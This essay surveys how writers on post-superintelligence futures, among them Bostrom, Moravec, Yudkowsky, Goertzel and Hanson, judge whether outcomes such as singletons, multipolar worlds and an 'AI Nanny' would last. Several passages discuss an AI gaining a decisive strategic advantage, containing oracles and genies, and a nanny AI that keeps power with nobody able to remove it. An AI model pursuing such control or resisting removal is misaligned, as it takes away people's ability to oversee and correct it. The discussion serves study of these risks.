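# Stability judgments in typologies of futures after superintelligence

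## What these lists classify and what it means to call an outcome stable

A scenario typology is a list that sorts possible futures into kinds by stated features, such as who holds power and whether humans survive. Since the late 1980s, several authors have drawn up such lists for the world after superintelligence, meaning an artificial system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The best known is from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each of its twelve entries in a line. Some authors also said which of their futures would last and which would turn into something else. These judgments are hard to compare because the authors use the word "stable" for several different things.

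The word "scenario" came to planning from theatre and film. Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, reportedly adopted it because it suggested a story more than a forecast. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) recounts this history and reviews more than 400 full and partial definitions of the term. It finds more agreement than people in the field believed there was: a scenario is set in the future, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of alternatives. These criteria do not require a scenario to be probable.

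People who study the future also classify their own studies, which is different from classifying futures. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) separates studies of what will happen from studies of what can happen or how to reach a chosen target. Typologies of superintelligent futures mostly cover what can happen, often to support decisions. For example, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios in *Advanced AI* to inform policy under deep uncertainty.

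Most of the lists classify outcomes by how many agents hold power at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at that level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a sufficiently enhanced upload (a human mind copied into a computer and run as software). A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach. In a multipolar outcome, several powerful agents, human or artificial, coexist and none rules the rest, as in today's world of states.

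How long an outcome would last matters because a very different one may replace it. Suppose someone prefers a world where people and machines trade peacefully under shared property law, but that world would give way after fifty years to the rule of a single machine. They would mostly be choosing the machine's rule. Durability also makes mistakes more serious. Bostrom points out that when one state stagnates, rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and the example of happier countries may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives. These concerns may become practical soon. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast AI progress, begins within ten years at over one in three, and expects new ways of making arrangements last to follow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence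 Explosion* (2025) also warns of lock-in, in which some values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time and people living later cannot change them.

### Four claims behind one word

Ecologists had this trouble with "stability" before writers on AI did. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, counted 163 definitions of 70 different stability concepts and judged the general term too ambiguous to be useful. They replaced it with three properties: staying essentially unchanged, returning to a former state after a disturbance, and persisting through time. Worlds with superintelligence also contain agents with motives, so writers who call such a world stable may be making claims about those motives that have no equivalent in ecology. "Stable" can therefore stand for four different claims about these worlds, which need to be separated.

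An arrangement may be self-enforcing, meaning that nobody inside it has a reason to change what they do. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, give the example of driving on the right in the United States. The law requires it, but people do it mainly because they expect everyone else to and want to avoid accidents. A law that put women on the right and men on the left would fail, however clearly it was written. The idea comes from game theory, and it raises a puzzle. If each player's behaviour is a best response to the others', it seems that only an outside cause could ever bring change. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, answer that an institution can set off processes that lead to its own end. For example, if people and machines agree on terms that suit everybody while the two are roughly matched, those terms might later stop suiting the machines,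 even without an outside shock.

Other arrangements hold because an enforcer, human or machine, can stop those who would change them. In the late 1990s traders on eBay relied on user feedback to tell whom to trust. As their numbers grew, the company had to add formal rules to discourage cheating and settle disputes. The arrangement survived because someone could deal with the many people who had a reason to cheat. Greif and Kingston add that police and judges are actors too, so an account of enforcement has to explain why they go on enforcing. This matters a great deal for superintelligence. Where the enforcer is an AI, much depends on goal retention, that is, on whether it keeps its original goals while it improves or replaces itself.

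A third meaning of "stable" is that the arrangement recovers from shocks. Recovery usually has limits. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) describes a "domain of attraction", a range of conditions within which a system returns to its equilibrium. Outside that range the system moves away from that equilibrium, which in the paper's predator-prey models can mean extinction. Lakes gradually returned to less extreme conditions after towns stopped discharging sewage into them. But sturgeon, herring and whitefish, which were heavily fished in the Great Lakes before 1930, collapsed and showed no sign of recovering when the fishing eased. A claim that an arrangement recovers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the shock and its size.

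Finally, an author may mean only that the arrangement lasts a long time. A glass vase can stand on a high shelf for forty years, even though nobody guards it and it would not mend itself if it fell. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* uses the word in this way when it discusses societies that are "stable for billions of years", and its author concedes that his main treatment of the idea is "pretty hand-wavy".

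Three of these four claims give reasons to expect an arrangement to last, namely that it is self-enforcing, has an effective enforcer, or recovers from shocks. The fourth, that it will last, is the prediction. An author who makes the prediction without giving any of the reasons leaves readers very little to check. One reason can also hold without the others. For example, a dictatorship may have a very effective enforcer but no capacity to recover if that enforcer fails once.

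Staying unchanged, the first property on Grimm and Wissel's list, is deliberately missing from these four. Nobody expects a civilization to stand still for millennia, and Holling warned that managing a fish stock for a constant yield might make extinction more likely. Only the feature that the typology sorts by has to persist. A world counts as the same outcome as long as it fits the same entry in the list, even if its art or population changes. Broad entries therefore last longer than narrow ones by construction, which is slightly awkward. "Machines hold power" can remain true through a dozen changes that would each end "this machine holds power under these rules".

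### Lasting, likely and good

Whether an outcome would last is a separate question from whether it is likely or good. Bostrom's short paper is unusually clear on this because he answers each question separately for a singleton. He thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form one. It could be good, bad or neutral, since it might end arms races but might also go wrong with nothing outside it to correct it. It "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges.

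People easily confuse an outcome's stability with its desirability or likelihood. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked members of the public which of Tegmark's scenarios they would prefer, but their answers are not evidence about which would last. Hatred of a world gives people a reason to change it, but whether they can depends on the enforcer, so the more tempting inference that a hated world could not last is also mistaken. Likelihood is a poor guide to stability too, because one outcome may be very hard to reach and just as hard to leave, while another may be the natural first result of a race between companies or states and disappear within a decade.

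### What to ask of each scenario

The typologies differ in length, date and purpose, so a fair comparison has to put the same questions to every entry:

- Who holds power?
- What keeps it so? It may be the participants' own interests, an enforcer, a capacity to recover, or nothing that the author names.
- What could end it?
- What would follow if it ended?
- What time span does the author have in mind?
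- How firmly does the author word the verdict?

Here, an outcome is durable for an author who expects it to persist for the period under discussion once it is in place. It is transient for an author who expects it to turn into a different outcome within that period. Both labels depend on the period, so the same outcome can be durable for an author concerned with this century and transient for one who thinks in millennia.

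Stability judgments differ in how much they claim. A writer who says a world "may be unstable" allows that it could last, which "will collapse" rules out. Some judgments are conditional, like Bostrom's, which depends on how security technology develops. Short summaries rarely have space for such conditions. In one-line descriptions of Tegmark's scenarios, Conn describes technological progress as "forever stymied" in one and "permanently curtailed" in another, without indicating how sure anyone is. An author who describes a future without mentioning its end has not claimed that it will never end.

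Grimm and Wissel also suggest checking whether an author has shown one stability property in one situation and then declared the whole system stable. For example, an argument that no human group could overthrow a ruling machine addresses rebellion, but not a change in the machine's goals or the arrival of a rival from elsewhere.

### How demanding a long span is

Tegmark's chapter on these scenarios is titled "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*. As a hypothetical illustration of how long that is for anything to last, suppose an arrangement has the same chance *p* of ending every year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

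| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A government with a 0.1% yearly risk of ending would be doing very well, with an even chance of lasting about 690 years, but it would have almost no chance of lasting 10,000. An even chance over that span requires a yearly risk of about 0.007%. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* gives one in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%, as the risk people tolerate for a single existing dam. A social order with that yearly risk would still probably end within 10,000 years.

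Human history has no example on this scale. *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?* (2018) lists some of the longest undertakings, including a bonsai in Italy that has had daily care for 1,000 years, the Great Wall of China, which successive dynasties built and repaired over about 2,000 years, and the genealogy of Confucius, kept up for 2,500 years. These were picked in hindsight, and an enormous number of other efforts lapsed, so they show that an undertaking can last 2,500 years but are little evidence of how likely that is.

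The assumption that an arrangement has the same chance of ending every year probably deserves little trust. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that some probability of ruin always remains, so anything without a systemic safeguard is eventually lost. This follows if the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level, but not if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks each year by a hundredth of its current size, the risks for all years add up to only about 10%, and the arrangement has roughly a 90% chance of never ending. A ruler that grew steadily better at spotting threats might be in this position, so long time spans alone don't rule out permanent arrangements.

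Risk can also rise, as it would in the kind of institution Greif and Laitin describe, which slowly undermines itself. Or it can look negligible for a long time and then jump. Holling recounts the history of a small crater lake in Italy whose ecosystem hardly changed while the land around it went from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the drainage, and the whole lake changed suddenly. A yearly risk estimated from the lake's long calm would have been tiny and useless for predicting that change.

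Even if the risk is constant, nobody knows what it is. Suppose someone thinks an arrangement's yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%. The correct way to estimate its chance of lasting 10,000 years is to average the survival chances at the two rates. This gives 45%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.001%. Averaging the rates first would give only 0.6%. Waiting would not settle the question quickly, because a century of survival is likely at either rate and would shift the even odds only to about 52 to 48 in favor of the lower one.

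## 1988 to 2012: the first classifications of who would end up in charge

The first writers to discuss the world after superintelligence mostly described a single future each. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described machines taking over all the work, people living comfortably on the proceeds for a time, and the machines then displacing them. Other writers asked what could keep such a world stable. By 2009 Bostrom had sorted humanity's possible futures into four families and argued that two of them become less likely over longer periods.

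### Moravec's long retirement

Moravec tied his forecasts to the growth of computing power. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and thought a thousandfold increase in computing power within the decade could bring them to the level of reptiles. In his talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he expected four generations of robots from 2000 on, each lasting about a decade, and he expected machines to surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years. The Futurist (1999), reporting on *Robot*, put the start of humanity's "long, idyllic retirement" at 2050 or later.

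Moravec thought human law would make this retirement possible. In a 1995 *Wired* article, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he called crafting and implementing the laws "the thing to do in the 21st century". People would then be like slave owners whose servants never complain and need no supervision. He also wanted to tax corporations, because people would still need an income once wages had disappeared. Elon University quotes his plan to pay the money out to everyone as lifelong social security, which would let people retire at birth.

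He expected the comfort and plenty to last "at least for a while". Such laws and taxes might weaken because the firms they bind would run on machines that outthink the people who write and enforce the rules. The tax would also slow the growth of the firms that pay it. Suppose that taxed firms grow by 7% a year, while a few firms beyond the reach of the tax, perhaps off the Earth, grow by 10%. After a century, an untaxed firm would be about sixteen times as large as a taxed one that started at the same size. Human incomes would come from the taxed firms, which would make up a shrinking share of the economy, and the untaxed firms would not need human customers or permission.

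The retirement Moravec describes is therefore temporary, although "long" and "for a while" leave open whether it lasts decades or millennia. He was vague about what comes next. According to The Futurist, he mused that people may end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets.

### The Sysop

Moravec's story includes nothing that could enforce the rules once machines are far ahead of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered having a machine enforce them. His book *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer, and mentions a superintelligence that serves as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) describes a talk Yudkowsky gave to five people in about 2001, in which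 the Sysop had absolute control, enforced safety and prevented rogue AIs. The post was published more than twenty years after the talk, so it is weak evidence for the details.

Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an advanced AI such as a Sysop. He also rejected designs that depend on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected them to work for a while and then "fail utterly in the long term". A Sysop could use its power to deal with rivals and rebels, but only its own goals could stop it from misusing that power. The scenario's stability therefore depends on whether the Sysop keeps those goals.

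Yet Yudkowsky did not want the goals frozen. He imagined a later researcher writing a better book, *Creating Friendlier AI*, with an entirely different philosophy. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would be smart enough to redesign itself to follow that philosophy. A Sysop built this way could stay in charge while its rules changed. But an AI open to better moral arguments may also be open to bad ones. Yudkowsky acknowledged this risk, listing as a possible design trade-off that sensitivity to philosophical context might make the morality more fragile.

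Yudkowsky's own views changed quickly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) replaced his 2001 account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He joked that the new text would not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that it had taken two days. Locking in the 2001 account would have preserved a view that he gave up within three years.

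### Competition and the case for a singleton

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gave the most detailed early argument that a world without a single authority could destroy most of what people value, even without a war or disaster. He presented this only as a possibility, to undermine the belief that biological or technological evolution can be trusted to keep improving things.

The argument relies heavily on uploads. Uploaded people could copy themselves, and the copies would need no childhood, so the population might double in days or less. The economy could not keep up, because even colonising space in all directions at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially, while unrestricted copying would increase the population exponentially. If the economy doubled every year and the population every month, income per head would fall by a factor of about 2,000 in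 the first year. Bostrom concludes that without limits on reproduction, average income would sink towards subsistence and a guaranteed minimum income scheme would quickly go bankrupt.

In such a world, small differences in efficiency determine who survives. Bostrom describes uploads that rent specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and then their decision-making. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose out over time. The eventual result might be a rich and technologically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games and art disappear because non-stop drudgery is more productive.

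Bostrom doubts that play might survive as a hard-to-fake sign of underlying quality, like a peacock's extravagant tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploaded minds would reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities with fewer resources than any display would take. Some hard-to-fake displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their wealth.

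People who value consciousness and play, whom Bostrom calls "eudaemonic agents", could spend their own money on preserving both. He thinks a free market would probably not protect these agents enough. More productive rivals might rob them, openly or through unfair laws. Even if property law held perfectly, those rivals would reach unclaimed resources in space first. Eudaemonic agents might also change their values, or have descendants with different ones. And their long-term survival is a public good, so each person can leave others to pay for it.

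Bostrom distinguishes people dying out from people keeping their property but owning an ever smaller share of everything. He counts both as disasters, the second because of the resources that would go to worthless ends. The second outcome could count as durable if the test is only whether people survive, but as transient if they must keep a meaningful share.

Bostrom's remedy is to change which kinds of minds succeed. For example, a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy things. But a state that did this alone would grow more slowly than its neighbours, and competition between states would undo its gains at home. States that foresaw this might drop their policies before anyone overtook them. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors. If ruthless competition is the default, the multipolar world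 is transient in the sense that matters to him, though he found "no strong reason either for or against" that assumption.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, disputes Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could stop competitive pressure, arguing that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each do so in principle. The first two are closer to Bostrom's view than they appear. A world government is a singleton, and sufficiently strong multilateral coordination would also count as one, because he allows a singleton to be a stable alliance of leading powers. Defensive advantage is a real alternative, because if attackers nearly always lose, a slow-growing society can survive beside fast-growing ones without a common ruler. Its share would still shrink, though, because it would get little of the unclaimed space.

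Bostrom also considers how an open war for resources might end. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives. Eudaemonic agents on the winning side would then be permanently safe, because their allies could not desert them. He regards the victorious alliance as a singleton reached by a wasteful and dangerous route. In this scenario, multipolar conflict gives way to a lasting alliance, but only if agents can make binding commitments, and the technology for that may never exist.

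*What is a Singleton?*, written in 2005 and published in 2006, gives more detail on what could hold such an order together. Bostrom suggests that all sufficiently advanced cultures might converge on the same values, or that a moral code might require its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents had adopted the code and could monitor one another, the rest would have a selfish reason to join. This is the self-enforcing kind of stability, which needs no ruler. However, the code needs a critical mass of followers to get started, and a large enough group could leave together and favour its own members instead.

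A superintelligent singleton might also stay mostly hidden from the inhabitants, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. Tegmark's protector god and gatekeeper scenarios from 2017 are similar. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligent singleton would be rigid or keep expanding its powers, as human bureaucracies tend to.

The paper's argument that a singleton will probably form at some point is much less developed than its definition of one. It extrapolates the historical growth of political units from bands to nation states and international bodies. It adds that one group could gain a decisive technological lead, or that a catastrophe could create support for world government, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. It also notes that cryptography could work against this by making centralised control harder. None of these points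 bears on how long a singleton would last, for which Bostrom relies on surveillance and mind control. In 2004 he had already warned that pursuing a singleton could make an oppressive regime "global and permanent".

### Collapse, plateau and the passage of time

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts futures by what happens to the human condition and leaves open who rules:

- **Extinction:** humanity dies out without any meaningful successor.
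- **Recurrent collapse:** advanced civilization falls and recovers, over and over.
- **Plateau:** technology levels off, either near today's level or somewhat above it, before it fundamentally changes human life.
- **Posthumanity:** at least one radical change occurs, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or any other change as profound.

For civilization to keep collapsing and recovering forever, an unusual cause would have to affect every advanced civilization, because otherwise one would eventually escape the cycle, yet never be severe enough to kill everyone. Bostrom compares this to a carefully calibrated mechanism that keeps civilization within a narrow range. There is no historical example, since all past collapses were local and other societies carried on.

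A plateau is also hard to explain. Physical law seems to allow posthuman technology. If the obstacle is a long series of hard but feasible steps, humanity will just take longer to get there. A complexity barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. People might decide to stop developing the technology, but then somebody has to explain how enough of them came to want this, how the ban reached every country and underground group, and why nobody overturned it in tens of thousands of years.

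Bostrom then argues that a pattern of repeated collapse and recovery becomes less probable over longer periods. Each cycle carries some chance that civilization reaches the posthuman level or goes extinct, and unless that chance falls to zero fast enough, the pattern will end with probability one. He says plateaus also become less probable, though they may have "a bit more staying power", because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could choose to preserve the status quo.

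As with yearly risks, much depends on how fast the chance falls. If *q*ₜ is the chance that the pattern ends in cycle *t*, the chance that it survives *n* cycles is (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ). As long as no single *q*ₜ equals one, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the *q*ₜ add up to infinity. Three made-up sequences show the difference:

| Chance of ending in successive cycles | Survives 9 cycles | Survives 99 cycles | Survives forever |
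|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 every time | 39% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

In the second row, the risk falls towards zero, but the pattern is still certain to end. In the third row, the risk falls faster, and the pattern has a 50% chance of never ending.

Bostrom's argument seems strong when applied to recurrent collapse. Every cycle brings civilization back to a level where it might break through or destroy itself, and it is hard to see why both chances would fade quickly and forever. Used-up fuel and ores might make later breakthroughs harder, but surviving knowledge would make them easier.

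"Eventually" can still be a very long time. If each cycle took 1,000 years and had a 1% chance of being the last, the pattern would have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting 100,000, the period Bostrom uses when he discusses extinction. His argument is about what happens eventually, so it can't by itself rule out collapse and recovery over the timescale of Tegmark's chapter. It also doesn't establish how the pattern would end. If the chances of breakthrough and extinction are the same in every cycle, the odds of which comes first depend only on their ratio. If breakthrough is three times as likely as extinction, it has a 75% chance of coming first, however many cycles there are.

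The argument is weaker for the plateau. A society is trivially less likely to stay within any range, including a posthuman one, for 10,000 years than for 1,000. The interesting claim is that the chance goes to zero. A regime that kept improving its surveillance could be in the third row of the table, as Bostrom partly concedes in his remark about staying power. But when he first discusses plateaus, he objects that mind control, or global surveillance used to steer human development, might itself change life enough to count as posthuman. If so, the regimes best able to preserve a plateau would no longer count as plateaus, and his later example of a lasting one might belong in another family.

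Posthumanity has an advantage over narrower categories because it has no upper limit and a single radical change is enough to qualify. Bostrom accepts that a posthuman world could revert to a human condition, but suggests that the yearly chance of this might decline once civilization has spread through space and survived the most dangerous inventions. That is a reasonable hope, but the same kind of falling risk could also preserve a plateau. A lower chance of reversion also would not show how long any particular posthuman government would last.

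The same test applies to Bostrom's singleton. A footnote in the 2004 paper describes how it could enforce its laws across a galaxy. Every colonising machine would have to have a basic desire to obey those laws and pass that desire on to its offspring. Checking would improve with technology until the probability of defection "asymptotically approaches zero". That is not enough by the standard of the 2009 paper. If the number of colonies doubled each generation, the chance of defection per colony would have to more than halve each generation, or new defections would keep occurring. These would not necessarily be fatal, since loyal neighbours might crush a lone defector. But a singleton that spreads would find it harder to prevent defection than one that stays at home, which may be why Bostrom adds that it could postpone colonisation until its control technology was good enough.

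Bostrom's own figure for existential disaster, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential, shows how easily the time period can change from one text to another. In the long paper, he reports having called any probability below 25% misguided, with no time limit. In a shorter reference-book entry, published the same year under the same title, he applies the same 25% to this century, which is a far stronger claim than applying it to all time.

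### A guardian meant to step down

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a way to bring about something like a plateau on purpose. People would build an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance, and it would hold back anything much smarter. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wondered whether such a machine might be the best path to a Singularity (the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI) that reflects human values. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, starts from the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if no Singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level machines lose the motivation to bring it about. Goertzel presents the AI Nanny as one way this could happen.

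Goertzel's nanny AI would deal with two of Bostrom's puzzles about a decision to stop, because it would apply the ban everywhere and guard it against later generations. People would still have to agree to build it. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Nanny AI* lists some of the properties Goertzel wanted. The nanny should be able to reinterpret its goals when people prompt it to, should prevent any technology that would hinder it, and should yield control to another AI at a predetermined time.

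The handover makes the nanny one of the earliest arrangements in this literature designed to end, but not every version includes one. In the 2012 paper, the nanny could either delay the Singularity until humanity understands how to do it well, or forestall it "eternally". In LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, it could run for a fixed time, until set conditions are met, or indefinitely. The nanny is transient in the first two cases and durable in the last, so its builders would decide which it is when they wrote its goals.

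A fixed date for the handover can arrive before anyone has built a safe successor, and the nanny would then have to hand the world to an unsafe one or break its promise. Setting conditions instead avoids this problem, but somebody has to judge whether they have been met. If the nanny judges, it decides when its own rule ends. If people judge, they might postpone the handover repeatedly, because ending a comfortable arrangement will always look riskier than keeping it for another decade. The nanny's duty to suppress technology also conflicts with the handover, since its successor has to be a technology powerful enough to replace it.

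Critics at the time concentrated on whether anyone could build a safe nanny. According to GreaterWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building one would require solving most if not all of the problems of Friendly AI. In a comment on *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a forum post about the proposal, Vladimir Nesov said that a nanny seemed even harder, because the usual problems apply and the machine must also carry out one specific wish. Goertzel accepted that a nanny would be risky, but thought it might be a necessary evil if new technology threatened disaster.

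The AI nanny's limited intelligence was supposed to make it manageable, but Yudkowsky had rejected that sort of safeguard in 2001 as bound to fail in the long term. His criticism applies less to a nanny that needs to hold for only a few decades than to one meant to last forever. Either way, stepping down is one more goal that the machine has to retain. If it lost that goal but kept its surveillance powers and its mandate to stop rivals, nobody could remove it.

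## 2014 to 2016: one ruler or many, in Bostrom and Hanson

Goertzel's nanny would hold its monopoly on power because people had agreed to build it that way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how one AI project could win such a monopoly without anyone's agreement, and what the world would look like if no project did. Two years later the economist Robin Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a detailed forecast of a world of competing uploads. He expected that world to last only a year or two of calendar time, which most of its inhabitants would experience as a very long time.

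### One leader or several

Bostrom sorts outcomes by whether one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it take over the world. A project that gains this lead and uses it forms a singleton, which Bostrom defined in 2005 as a single top-level authority. If no project gains this lead, the outcome is multipolar.

Whether one project or several reach superintelligence depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or more. He compares its length with the gap between the leading project and the next. In past technology races, that gap was usually between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.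 A fast takeoff would therefore probably finish before a second project started its own, while a slow one would give several projects time to start theirs.

Suppose two projects improve at the same steady rate and one is six months ahead. The leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every two years, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week.

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect a singleton to last. First, an AI with almost any final goal has a reason to keep that goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would not pursue the present one. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to impress others who can inspect them, but a singleton has no rivals and so has less need to impress anyone. Second, a patient singleton that takes existential risks seriously and faces no intelligent opposition would need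 only modest abilities to survive and eventually settle much of the reachable universe. Katja Grace (2014) discusses how low this threshold is in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book. This argument supports the claim that a wise singleton could last, but not that the winner of a race would be wise, and a race may well favour projects that take risks.

Grace also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that more intelligence need not bring correspondingly more power. If he is right, a project could be far ahead in intelligence and still be unable to suppress its rivals. A partial reply is that a lead in AI can also mean more or faster machines.

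Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a multipolar outcome is more likely, because intelligence has diminishing returns, hardware is slow to scale and the competitors are close together. Millidge describes the result as a "stable-ish equilibrium", or at least a long period with many AIs of roughly equal power. These are quite different predictions. The three reasons make it harder for a leader to break away in the early years, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anybody will pull ahead over the following thousand years.

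### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom also sorts AIs by the job they do. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own, possibly pursuing very long-range goals. A tool is supposed to resemble ordinary software, with no goals of its own.

Of these, only the sovereign could do its job indefinitely without further instructions. Bostrom does not predict that any of the four would stay in its role, and he notes that each could do more or less what the others do. People could ask an oracle to design a sovereign, order a genie to behave like one, or build a sovereign whose only aim was to answer questions.

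At first sight oracles look much safer than genies, and genies safer than sovereigns. The differences shrink on inspection:

- **Oracles** are easier to contain, because they only need to produce answers. But the answers could give whoever controls the oracle enormous power, with little protection against foolish or malicious use.
- **Genies** have to act in the world, so strict physical containment defeats their purpose. Anyone willing to impose it might as well ask for blueprints. A genie with a very broad command may also change a great deal before it next pauses, which makes it hard to tell from a sovereign.
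- **Sovereigns** are harder to correct, but a well-designed one would not depend on the character of a single human operator.
- **Tools** may need to search a huge range of possible plans to solve hard problems. The search can turn up a plan that meets the stated criterion in a harmful way, even if the software wants nothing.

Yudkowsky had made a related objection to oracles, which Grace quotes. He argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, including what knowledge to gather and how to improve its own code, so "just answering questions" still involves a lot of purposeful activity.

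A genie or sovereign could describe what it was about to do and let people veto it. Grace doubts this would help much. The AI would have to compress an enormous future into a short conversation, and if it misunderstood human values, it would not know which details to point out. A preview would help mainly when the AI suspects that something might bother people but isn't sure.

She also asks how stable the four roles are, and how well genies would do in a world with many sovereigns. Checking in with a person once a day might add little delay, but waiting for a person to understand every internal decision would be very slow, so supervised AIs could lose out to unsupervised ones. A singleton could accept the delay because it has no competitors, so human supervision seems more likely to last under one ruler than among many. This is a problem for anyone who favours a multipolar world as a way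 of keeping people in charge.

### Wages and horses

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes begins with the economy. According to Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are strong. An employer would then pay a person no more than the price of a machine that does the same work. If a person needs $10 a day to live and the machine costs $1 a day, the wage falls to about $1, so the person could still find a job but could not live on the pay.

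Bostrom compares this with what happened to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive before cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of them to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, bone meal, leather and glue. The comparison is a warning against the usual argument that machines will keep raising human wages because they have done so for two centuries. American horse numbers later recovered to several million, largely because people could afford to ride for pleasure, so a horse's upkeep now depends mostly on its owner's tastes.

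The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Grace quotes, disagrees about wages. He says smart machines will always complement human workers, though not the same workers as before. He predicts that people who work well with machines will become very rich and employ others as something like personal servants. Grace accepts that machines have mostly complemented workers so far. But she finds it hard to imagine a person earning more than a machine costs to run once the machine can do everything a person can.

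Some customers may still prefer human workers. Bostrom notes that buyers today pay extra for goods made by particular groups of people, such as indigenous craftspeople. Jobs like these could survive any advance in machines, as long as the customers who prefer human work still have money. If wages have collapsed elsewhere, most of that money has to come from owning assets, so Cowen's servants depend on their employers' wealth.

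### Income from capital

People, unlike horses, own capital. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post that summarizes the chapter and shares the book's title, quotes Bostrom's claim that total human income "would grow astronomically" if people kept owning the capital. Even someone who started with nothing "could become extremely rich" through taxation or gifts, since a tiny fraction of such fortunes would be enough to support everyone else.

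This holds only if people keep what they own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that people would keep their position even if the rule of law held. It compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned almost all the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents. But many aristocratic families remained comfortable long after losing power, so the comparison is stronger evidence against lasting human rule than against lasting human income.

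Population growth is another threat, as in Bostrom's 2004 argument, if new people and digital minds draw on a common pool of resources. Grace notes that this need not happen if parents have to support their offspring from their own wealth. She adds that selection would eventually increase the population even without AI.

Bostrom suggests that by the end of this process, most biological humans could be "idle rentiers" living meagrely on savings or state subsidies. Anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality would exist, but most people might be unable to afford them. Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 18*, doesn't think this is especially likely. She thinks people would do quite well if they had some capital, did not lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and did not multiply too fast.

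The disagreement is partly about timing. Suppose the economy doubles every year, the human population doubles every 25 years, and people keep the same share of total income. After 25 years, the economy is about 34 million times as large, and average human income is about 17 million times as high. Biological people can't reproduce fast enough to become poor unless growth slows greatly or their share of income collapses. Grace could therefore be right about the first few decades and Bostrom about a much later period.

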